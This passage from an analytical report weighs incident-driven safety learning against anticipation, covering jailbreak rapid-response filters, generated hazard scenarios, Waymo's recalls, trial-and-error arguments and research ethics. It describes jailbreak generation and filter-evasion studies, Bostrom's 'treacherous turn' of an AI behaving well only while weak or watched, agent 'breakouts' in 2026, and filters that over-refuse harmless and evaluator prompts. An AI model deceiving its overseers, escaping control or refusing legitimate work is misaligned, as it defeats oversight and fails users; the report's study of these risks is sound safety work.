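Most of the evidence concerns *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers its developer trained it to refuse. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers should not rely on finding a defence that resists every jailbreak, but should also learn to block each new type soon after it appears. Their method has three steps:

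1. Someone finds a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises how it works and writes variants that apply the same approach to other harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains an input filter, a separate model that checks each prompt before the main model answers it, on these variants and on harmless prompts.

In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the developer saw one example of each of six types of jailbreak and generated 1,000 variants per type. Retraining the filter on these variants cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%, averaged over three language models. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which were meant to represent attackers who adapt, by 93.6%. The researchers chose the alterations themselves, so real attackers might find more effective ones.

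When the researchers retrained the filter on only the original examples, repeated many times, attacks succeeded 12% of the time. When they used 1,000 variants per type, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less than using more variants did.

In the running example, acting on one recognised incident and putting a new filter into use a day later would cut expected failures from 190 to 20. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

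| Recognised incidents needed | Lag in days | Failures before people act | Failures during the lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 50 | 140 | 190 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Most of the reduction in failures comes from the shorter lag. Generating variants shortens the lag only if collecting examples caused the delay. A company that needs two weeks to approve and install any change would still have 150 failures.

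Variants also don't raise the probability that people recognise a failure. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect harmful answers after the model has sent them. If people recognised only one failure in 50, the first recognised incident would come after 50 failures on average, and the total would be 60 failures even with a one-day lag.

The filter also lets some attacks through. If every later attacker used an altered version and the filter stopped 93.6% of them, the product would still fail about 0.64 times a day, or more than 230 times a year. The next recognised incident would come after about 16 days, and the developer would then have to repeat the process.

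Acting on a single incident is safer with language models than with drug side effects, because people can usually read the harmful answer itself. But if someone misjudges that incident, the model will write a thousand variants that repeat the mistake.

### Tests on later attacks and real traffic

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the method on attacks that people devised later. The report covers filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system and split them in half by date. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Later attacks by people are a more realistic test than Peng and colleagues' alterations, but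 these attackers were testers, and Anthropic started with thousands of prompts rather than one of each type.

Anthropic could make a new filter in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but deploying it sometimes took days more. The company expected it could often respond to a new jailbreak within one to ten days by adjusting its filters. In the running example, if one recognised incident is needed, that range gives a total of 20 to 110 failures. Attacks that expose a more basic weakness could take weeks or months to address.

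The first example can come from testing instead of a harmful incident. Anthropic offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting jailbreaks that work across a wide range of dangerous questions. If a paid tester finds a jailbreak before anyone misuses it, the developer can start building a defence from that example before any harm occurs.

Since April 2026, the security company Sangfor has updated its commercial filter mainly with generated examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats by June. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

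Ming and colleagues tested the updates on real customer traffic, excluding the examples they had used to generate training data. For requests for help with gambling, the updated filter caught 99% of harmful requests, up from 43%, and blocked 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 18%. The incidents were real, but the researchers do not say that they all occurred after the update, so the test may not show how well the filter handled later changes in the threat.

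Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples of a threat, which can cancel the benefit of its speed when failures are rare. If all 30 had to be recognised incidents, the running example would have 300 failures before anyone acted and 10 more during a one-day lag, for a total of 310 compared with the original 190. The faster system would reduce the total only above about 19 failures a day. At 1,000 failures a day, it would cut the total from 14,050 to 1,300. For new jailbreaks, Sangfor's staff avoid some of this wait by also collecting examples from internal tests, research papers and security forums.

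A developer may be able to skip retraining altogether. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks up similar attacks in a database, so adding a newly discovered attack to the database updates the defence.

Any such defence needs regular updates because attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own past judgements, with no new human labels, reduced the average share missed from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually, but it failed on entirely new kinds of jailbreak.

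To find new attacks, Piet and colleagues separated the suspicious part of a prompt from its request, then combined that part with other requests that the model should refuse. If the model answered them, the prompt was probably a jailbreak. This check caught some new attacks that the retrained detector missed, so it could supply the first recognised incident, which multiplying known incidents cannot do.

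### Inventing attacks before they happen

An invented incident can describe something that has never happened, while a replay of past use contains only requests that people have already made. Anthropic's filters started with invented examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how developers write rules about what a model may discuss, then have language models generate harmful and harmless examples from those rules. The researchers recommend checking that each invented attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training, because poor examples can make a filter worse.

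People then tried to defeat these filters, which tested them much better than more invented examples would have. According to Anthropic, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version, and none found a single approach that produced detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. The filters Anthropic put into use were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to defeat.

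Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, tried to generate a wider range of attack-like prompts. They trained a model to disguise harmful requests, using 600 pairs of plain and disguised requests. They then trained six more versions in turn, rewarding each for writing prompts that stayed harmful and on topic but differed from those of earlier versions. They used the resulting prompts to train language models to refuse such requests.

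Liu and colleagues judged realism by comparing how a language model represents each text internally, as a long list of numbers. On a two-dimensional map of these representations, the invented prompts lay closer to real attacks than ordinary safety training data did. But the invented prompts were much weaker than most real attacks. They got harmful answers from the original models 8% to 20% of the time, compared with 12% to 100% for three established attack methods. Liu and colleagues present this weakness as a sign that their prompts would be of little use to attackers. It also suggests that the prompts lack something that makes real attacks work.

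The defence had uneven results against five attack methods. Training Llama 3.1 on the invented prompts alone cut one method's success rate from 76% to 4%, but another's only from 100% to 78%. Across the three models tested, the second method still succeeded 68% to 92% of the time. Adding the invented prompts to existing safety data usually worked better than using either alone. Since other researchers had already published all five methods, the study does not show whether the invented prompts would have prepared a model for attacks that came later.

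### Inventing aviation hazards

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) generates scenarios from reports to ASRS, the voluntary aviation reporting scheme. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a declared emergency. A language model then proposes a combination of factors, such as icing, darkness and a failed component, and writes an account of how they led to that outcome.

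The best basic version produced invalid output, such as nonexistent categories, 13% of the time. An improved version removes this problem by using a search algorithm to choose the factors, then has the language model write the account.

The search favours combinations with precedents. For each size of combination, it calculates what share of the possible combinations has occurred at least once with the chosen outcome, and adds the shares together. Suppose a scenario has three factors. If past reports contain all three separately and two of the three pairs, but never all three together, the score is:

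3/3 + 2/3 + 0/1 ≈ 1.67

The highest possible score is 3. One precedent counts as much as a thousand, so the score measures whether something like the scenario has happened before, not how likely it is to happen again.

To judge realism, Mascia and colleagues compared each scenario with the most similar of 1,993 real reports that they had set aside. For the best basic version, a scenario and its closest match shared an average of 46% of the factors found in either one. The scenarios resembled real reports significantly more than random combinations of factors did, but no more than the combinations from older algorithms that produce only the factors.

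This way of measuring realism penalises originality, because a scenario copied from a past report would score perfectly and a correct warning about something unprecedented would score badly. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that expert ratings could capture plausible events that their measure misses. They use "novel" to mean a new combination of known factors, not a previously unknown failure mode. Their source material also consists mostly of hazards that somebody noticed and survived.

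They did not test whether the scenarios predicted later incidents or whether any airline became safer by using them. For now, the tool is best seen as a way to give analysts more possibilities to consider, though analysts would still have to decide which scenarios justify a change in training or equipment.

### Inventing crashes for driverless cars

Generated driving scenarios have an advantage because a developer can run the driving software in them and see what it does. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) notes that older ways of generating scenarios often produced unrealistic cases with little variety. Developers now use language models and video generators to try to make scenarios more realistic and varied.

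In *Seeking to Collide*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) began with recorded traffic from Waymo's public data. A language model chose the most dangerous move a nearby car could make, and software planned a smooth path a real car could follow. If the result was not dangerous enough, the system revised it. The average minimum time to collision fell from 1.62 to 1.08 seconds, and 75% of the scenarios ended in a crash.

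These figures measure how dangerous the scenarios are, not how often real drivers behave this way or how many of the crashes a good driver could have avoided. Training a car on unavoidable crashes might only make it too cautious in ordinary traffic. Mei and colleagues did not use the scenarios to improve a car and then test it on later real crashes.

Waymo now generates scenes with a system based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo (2026) says this lets it explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet", and that the system produces both camera images and the distance measurements that its cars use. Gizmodo lists tornadoes, floods and falling branches among the examples. Such scenes can look convincing and still be wrong about how a car moves in deep water or how other drivers react.

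People also tend to think of dramatic dangers first. Pulling over, as the Cruise car did after its crash, is a routine manoeuvre. Engineers could easily have simulated it with a person trapped under the car, but someone would first have had to think of that situation.

### Failures that the examples leave out

Inventing incidents prevents harm only from failure modes that the inventor anticipates. If a developer anticipated half of all failure modes like the one in the running example and built a perfect defence against each, the average total would fall from 190 to 95. But nobody knows in advance what share a developer will anticipate, and nobody can estimate it from invented incidents, because their frequencies depend on the generator and the Good–Turing estimate needs incidents from real use.

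Multiplication covers an even narrower range, since a thousand variants of one incident usually show the same failure mode. The quality of the variants also depends on the generator's knowledge. The one threat that Sangfor's system failed to stop used a language with little training data. The models that wrote the examples were weak in that language, and after two failed attempts the company's staff took over.

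A filter may also do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on public test sets and on 145 newly written prompts. The filter with the best score on the public tests dropped from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new prompts, while another lost only 6.5 percentage points. The large drop may mean that the first filter's training data included the public tests. Either way, developers need to test a defence on examples from a different source than its training data.

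Even a good defence against rare failures can fail to prevent serious harm if its updates come too late. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer could do great damage. Anthropic's case for its filters depends on the opposite assumption, that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for a few days would then be of limited use, but if one conversation is enough, the harm may be complete before anyone writes the first synthetic variant of the jailbreak.

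### Blocking harmless requests

Retraining a filter on attacks can make it block legitimate requests that resemble them. In Anthropic's test, the filter blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced but harmless biology questions after retraining, up from 17.9%. Peng and colleagues found only a small rise in refusals of ordinary prompts, but they took those prompts from the same public collection as the harmless training examples, which may have made the result look better.

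Small error rates matter because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Piet and colleagues report their main results for a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. In a product with ten million uses a day, that detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them to prevent ten failures. This could be worthwhile if each failure helped someone build a weapon, but not if it only produced a rude word.

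Developers can reduce the problem by inventing harmless examples as well. About half of the 4,000 examples that Sangfor generates for each threat are harmless. For gambling, these include requests for information that discourages it, so that the filter does not learn to block the whole subject. The mix of easy and difficult examples also matters. When Ming and colleagues trained a new filter only on examples that the old one found difficult, it blocked 8.8% of harmless requests in the gambling test, compared with 1.5% when they included some easy examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later version of Anthropic's filters with fewer false alarms, suggests using training data that better reflects real traffic.

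A developer can also make each false alarm less disruptive. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Fable models and sends many flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. It acknowledges that the checks still flag some harmless requests. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June 2026 because the system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

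## The argument for learning through early release

Replays, drills and invented incidents all leave some failures for real users to find. Some people conclude that developers should release a useful product early and learn the rest from experience. Their argument has four premises:

- Real use reveals failures that tests miss.
- The product already does no more harm than whatever it replaces.
- The more people use the product, the sooner its failures come to light.
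- The lessons prevent more harm later than early release causes now.

If all four are true, waiting does more harm than good. The evidence for them is strong for some products and almost absent for others.

### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known defence of this view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared *anticipation*, in which a central authority tries to prevent errors before anyone makes them, with *resilience*, in which many people try things independently, make mistakes and recover from them. He called the demand for safety in advance "trial without error". People often learn how dangerous a product is by using it, so a regulator who forbids its use until the evidence is complete also prevents people from gathering that evidence. Society loses the product's benefits in the meantime, including any that would have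 made people safer.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, explains his "rule of sacrifice", under which a whole system can adapt to new dangers only if its parts take risks. For example, one firm may go bankrupt while its competitors learn from its mistake. Wildavsky added that backups protect a system only if they don't fail together with the parts they back up. CrowdStrike's update violated this condition because it reached every customer at once. He also wrote that people must "sample the unknown in small doses". His argument therefore supports early release more strongly than wide release.

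Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Short accepts that some early risks are necessary for long-term safety, but thinks Wildavsky took the idea too far. Society has become safer while adopting new technologies, and Wildavsky inferred from this that trial and error works. Short replies that government monitoring of public health probably contributed to the improvement. He also objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms without much attention to who received them, and assumed that companies' short-term interests favour learning from mistakes.

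People have since used the argument in debates about AI. The American Enterprise Institute (2024) used it to criticise SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, for assuming that a government committee could choose the proper safety measures.

### The RAND forecast for driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND put numbers on the cost of waiting. Their model, which Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, document, calculates how many people would die on American roads each year with and without driverless cars. Its user must supply the assumptions:

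- how much people would drive without the new cars, and how safe ordinary cars would become;
- when driverless cars arrive, how quickly they spread and whether they make people travel more;
- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve and whether owners can upgrade cars they already have.

Kalra and Groves used the model in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) to compare releasing the cars when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Waiting for a safer car did not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions they explored. It led to about the same number of deaths at best, and more than half a million additional deaths at worst. Over shorter periods, early release was better under most but not all conditions.

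RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures in the study. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years because buyers trust them sooner.

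Agreement among 500 futures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one model produced them all and the researchers chose the range of assumptions. RAND also discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the report.

### If cars can improve without wide use

Kalra and Groves believed that driverless cars would improve much faster once many people used them. Deaths under the two policies could be comparable if the cars improved rapidly without wide use, but *The Enemy of Good* calls this implausible. The result depends at least partly on that judgement, which may be less sound now because simulation has advanced since 2017.

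A simplified calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose that 37,000 people a year would die on the roads without driverless cars, and that the cars' share of miles and their safety both rise steadily. The lives saved each year are then:

37,000 × share of miles × reduction in risk

If the cars were released in 2020, they would account for 20% of miles by 2030 and be about 63% safer, saving about 4,700 lives that year. The table gives cumulative totals to 2070. As in RAND's two examples, adoption takes 40 years after early release and 30 years after late release.

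| When the cars become 90% safer | Lives saved with release in 2020 | Lives saved by waiting until they are 90% safer | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 with early release, 2040 without it | 777,000 | 400,000 | 377,000 |
| 2035 under both policies | 777,000 | 533,000 | 244,000 |
| 2025 under both policies | 797,000 | 799,000 | None |

The totals are lower than RAND's because this version leaves out growth in travel, but waiting until 2040 again saves only about half as many lives. If early release doesn't speed up learning, waiting until 2035 still leads to 244,000 more deaths. So about two-thirds of the extra deaths in the original comparison come from delaying a product that is already safer, and one-third from slower learning.

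Better simulation therefore weakens the argument by reducing the advantage of learning from users and shortening the wait. If simulation made the cars 90% safer by 2025, waiting would cause no extra deaths, as long as people adopted the safer cars faster. If adoption took 40 years under both policies, even this five-year wait would cause about 130,000 extra deaths.

The same arithmetic would justify releasing a car that is 10% more dangerous than a human driver, as long as it became 90% safer by 2035. Few people would use it at first, so it would cause only about 28 extra deaths in its first 18 months, and it would save about 771,000 lives by 2070. Requiring the product to be no worse than what it replaces therefore makes little difference to the total. The requirement mainly protects the people exposed to the early version, which matters if it is wrong to sacrifice them for later users.

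A product that is safer on average can still leave some people worse off. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that risk can shift from one group to another while the total falls. For example, an automated car could protect its passengers better than a human driver does but be more dangerous to pedestrians.

Kalra herself did not recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. The 2023 Cruise crash led to such a backlash against Cruise, although the company's incomplete disclosure was also to blame.

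### Waymo's record to late 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, they had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, whoever was at fault, which is 95% fewer than the 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians, so there is no sign that the cars shifted risk from passengers to people on foot.

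Independent researchers also found a large advantage over human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, which American insurers fund, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the same study found 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

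This record supports the premise that the product is no worse than what it replaces, at least on city streets. It is less clear on deaths, the outcome RAND's model counts. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, too few for a reliable comparison.

Waymo's record casts doubt on the premise that a product needs wide use to improve. Its cars have already passed RAND's thresholds of 75% on injury crashes and 90% on serious ones, though their total mileage is less than 0.01% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive in a year. Rapid improvement without wide deployment now looks much more plausible than it did in 2017, although Waymo needed years of real driving as well as simulation.

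The injury rate has not obviously improved further with more driving either. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes and a 92% reduction in serious crashes. These figures are cumulative, so recent improvements show up slowly, and harder routes could have hidden some of them.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company had more trouble. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without passengers. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly drove past ramp closures and into construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reports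 more than a dozen incidents. Waymo paused freeway trips, announced a recall and gradually resumed the service from late July.

The corrections did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. One car also tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips in every city that had them.

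By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once for the closed-lane problem and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It was still working on a remedy for one of the two problems. For the time being, it was keeping the cars off freeways because of the closed-lane problem.

These events support the premise that real use reveals failures that tests miss, since years of testing had not removed this one. They also show that an organisation can get plenty of warnings and still fail to fix the fault. In October and November, people recognised 11 near misses in 40 days, after more than a dozen earlier incidents and a recall. More exposure would have supplied more examples, but the organisation does not seem to have lacked them.

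The suspension is consistent with Waymo's safety record on city streets, but like Bishop's teleswitch, it shows why a good record in one setting is weak evidence about another. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by older versions.

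Suspending a safer product also causes harm. When its cars were driving about four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right and human drivers had taken over all the trips, stopping the whole service for eight weeks would have led to about seven more such crashes. California restricted only freeway driving and let the city service continue, which avoided most of this harm.

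### A product with no measured baseline

The argument is much harder to apply to a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. A driverless car can be compared with human drivers, but a chatbot may replace time with friends, a call to a crisis line, a video game or nothing at all. The alternative differs from person to person, and nobody keeps records of most of these alternatives. A developer therefore can't assume that the chatbot is no worse than what it replaces.

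Companion chatbots can cause slow harms that tests of single replies miss. Real use can reveal these harms, but only if someone follows users for months. Otherwise the company sees longer conversations and good ratings, which may occur with either a helpful friendship or a harmful dependence.

Wider use also does not necessarily produce the lesson sooner. If dependence takes six months to develop, it will not show up in a week even among a million users, and all of them will have been using the product for six months when the first clear cases appear. Having more users speeds up the discovery of rare failures that happen quickly, such as a car braking for no reason, but does little to reveal slow, fairly common harms any earlier.

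Suppose 5% of people would develop depression over six months without the chatbot and 6% would with it. A randomised trial would need about 8,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by the same formula used for staged rollouts. About 83 extra people would become depressed during the trial. If the company instead gave the chatbot to ten million people for six months, about 100,000 extra people would become depressed, and without a control group the company might still not know why.

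The percentages are invented, but the comparison would be similar for any common harm that develops slowly. An early release to a small group, with a proper comparison, can reveal as much as a general launch, and it also provides the missing baseline.

It is also unclear whether later benefits would outweigh the early harm. In the driverless-car calculation, most of the harm from waiting came from withholding a product that was already safer. If a chatbot's average effect is unknown, delaying its release could cause harm or prevent it. Some people in distress may be better off with the chatbot, and a delay could hurt them, which is a good reason to measure the average effect soon rather than assume that it is positive.

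### Failures that allow no second attempt

Learning in all of these cases depends on people surviving the failure and being able to use what they learn. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this condition fails for events that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Humanity cannot learn from its own extinction, so he concluded that it must foresee such dangers and act before the first one occurs. Even one such event would be too many, but k in the estimate k/d + L × T is at least one.

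Wildavsky would have agreed in part. *Searching for Safety* accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But his later rule was to rely on resilience whenever people cannot predict a danger well or do not know how to prevent it, which is true of many possible catastrophes from new technology. The rule is reasonable only when an error leaves survivors who can adapt.

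Bostrom's point means that a long list of recoverable failures, however well people learned from them, is no evidence that trial and error would work for an unrecoverable one. It does not make all precaution worthwhile, because delay can prolong other dangers that the technology would have reduced, and a very small chance of extinction may be hard to estimate.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied a mathematical version of the problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025). Ordinary learning algorithms try many actions and make up for early losses with later gains, as in the bandit problem. In this version, one mistake can cause a loss that later gains can't make up for. The paper therefore scores an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of its chances in each round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has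 only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

The agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent must keep asking in a substantial share of rounds or it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows a pattern that an ordinary algorithm could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe comes close to the mentor's. This is partly because the agent asks whenever a situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already shown that the action is appropriate.

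This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- a mentor exists who knows how to act safely, and answers before the agent has to act;
- what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations;
- the agent can measure how similar two situations are;
- the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and for some kinds of behaviour, no opponent can choose each new situation precisely.

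A hospital could meet most of these conditions when it trains a junior doctor. They are less likely to hold for a highly capable AI system doing something new, because there may be nobody who knows which actions are safe. The system may also misjudge which situations are familiar. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 treated real computer systems as part of a simulation, so a rule to ask for help in unfamiliar situations might not have worked.

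### Whether small failures warn of large ones

A defender of trial and error can reply that smaller failures with the same cause may come before a catastrophe, and people can learn from those instead.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania supports this reply. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The company did not pass the warning on to other plants in time. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake at nearly full power, and about half of the core melted.

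In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his view that avoiding all risk is the greatest risk. The accident released little radiation, and it led American operators to improve their training and begin sharing incident reports systematically. A smaller failure had already shown the danger, but that warning achieved nothing because nobody sent it to the people who needed it.

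Small failures can also mislead people if they have different causes from large ones. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Those rates mostly reflected injuries from accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with the pressure and flammable liquids that cause explosions.

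An AI system could also make learning from incidents harder by behaving well only while it is weak or under observation. Bostrom described this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a "treacherous turn". A system with harmful aims might cooperate until it was powerful enough to succeed without cooperating, so a long record of good behaviour would not reveal the danger. It is uncertain whether future systems will do this. In the breakouts of 2026, by contrast, the agents' failures were visible in their records and gave developers a warning before anything worse happened.

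Even when small and large failures share a cause, the large one may come first by chance. Suppose that, in the product that fails ten times a day, one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic. About 190 failures occur before people have a working defence, so the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 17%. If people recognised every failure, acted on the first and had a fix in use within a day, only about 11 failures would occur. The chance would then fall to about 1%, which would still be far too high for a product that could kill millions of people.

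## Whether early users may be asked to bear the cost

Releasing a product early may be unfair to the people it harms, even if it prevents more harm than it causes. A company whose vehicle injures a pedestrian cannot justify the injury to her by explaining that the crash improved its software, even if the improvement later saves ten other people. Whether she has been treated fairly depends on what she knew, what she stood to gain, whether she could have refused the risk, and what the company does for her afterwards.

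### New technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, because people discover some of its effects only by using it. He calls a technology experimental when there is too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is experimental only in some respects, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but have hardly begun to store waste that must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

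The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. Van de Poel thinks this test cannot work for most technologies. Developers often cannot identify everyone a product may affect. Even if they could, asking each person would give everyone a veto over something that might benefit millions. Developers also cannot inform people about risks that nobody knows about. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent for everyone, but van de Poel replies that a unanimous vote would be too hard to get and a majority vote may not count as consent.

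He therefore took the requirements in three codes of research ethics (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule), sorted them under four principles and adapted them to technology. This produced 16 conditions.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Someone monitors the effects while respecting privacy. 3. Those in charge can change or stop the experiment, and are willing to. 4. They contain risks as far as is reasonable. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. 6. They keep the set-up flexible, so that society does not become locked into the technology. 7. The experiment does not undermine resilience. |
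| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. 9. Responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment are clear. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The people involved are informed. 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment. 12. The people involved can influence it. 13. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or benefit particularly. 15. The distribution of hazards and benefits is fair. 16. Harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, victims receive compensation. |

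Van de Poel does not require a new technology's benefits to outweigh its risks, because people rarely know enough about it to compare them. He replaces individual consent with approval by a democratic body, and relies on conditions 12 to 16 to stop the majority from sacrificing a few people for its own good. He allows strong moral reasons to override any condition, and warns against using the conditions as a checklist.

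Staged rollouts help meet conditions 3 and 5, and simulated failures help meet condition 1. But when Robaey and Simons (2015) compared existing policies for uncertain technologies with six values in *Responsible Management of Social Experiments*, they found justice lacking. Cruise's operation in San Francisco met several of the conditions, since state regulators had approved it and the cars recorded what happened around them. But pedestrians could withdraw only by staying off the streets, and Cruise kept its driverless cars running for weeks after it knew about the fault. Character.AI had teenage users well before it announced a separate model for them, so it is hard to see how it met condition 14.

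### How medicine treats its first subjects

Research ethics has dealt with unequal burdens for longer than technology policy has. In 1979 a US national commission published the Belmont Report, partly in response to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The commission based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and it defined justice as fairness in who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. It gave the example of nineteenth-century hospitals, where doctors did research mainly on poor patients in the wards and private patients got most of the benefit.

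The commission applied this principle to both individuals and groups. Researchers should not offer promising treatments only to patients they favour, or choose "undesirable" people for risky studies. They should involve adults before children, and should not rely on groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results. By this standard, it would be unfair to learn about a chatbot's dangers mainly from lonely teenagers if the resulting product were for office workers.

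The first people to take a new drug are often healthy volunteers who expect no medical benefit. Researchers first test the drug on animals, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and the volunteers receive payment and can leave the trial. These precautions can still fail. In March 2006, researchers in London gave the experimental drug TGN1412 to six healthy men about ten minutes apart, and all six developed multiple organ failure. They survived, but if the researchers had waited a day after the first dose, the other five would have escaped harm. European regulators later advised researchers to stage such trials, giving the drug to one person first and waiting before giving it to others.

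Surgeons learning a new operation cannot start with healthy volunteers. *The Learning Curve*, a 2002 essay by the surgeon Atul Gawande, describes how a London children's hospital replaced an operation for a heart defect with a better one called the switch. About 6% of babies had died during or soon after the old operation. Of the first 70 who had the switch, 18 died, about 14 more than would be expected at the old death rate. Of the next 100, five died. Babies who survived the switch could expect to live to about 63, compared with 47 after the old operation.

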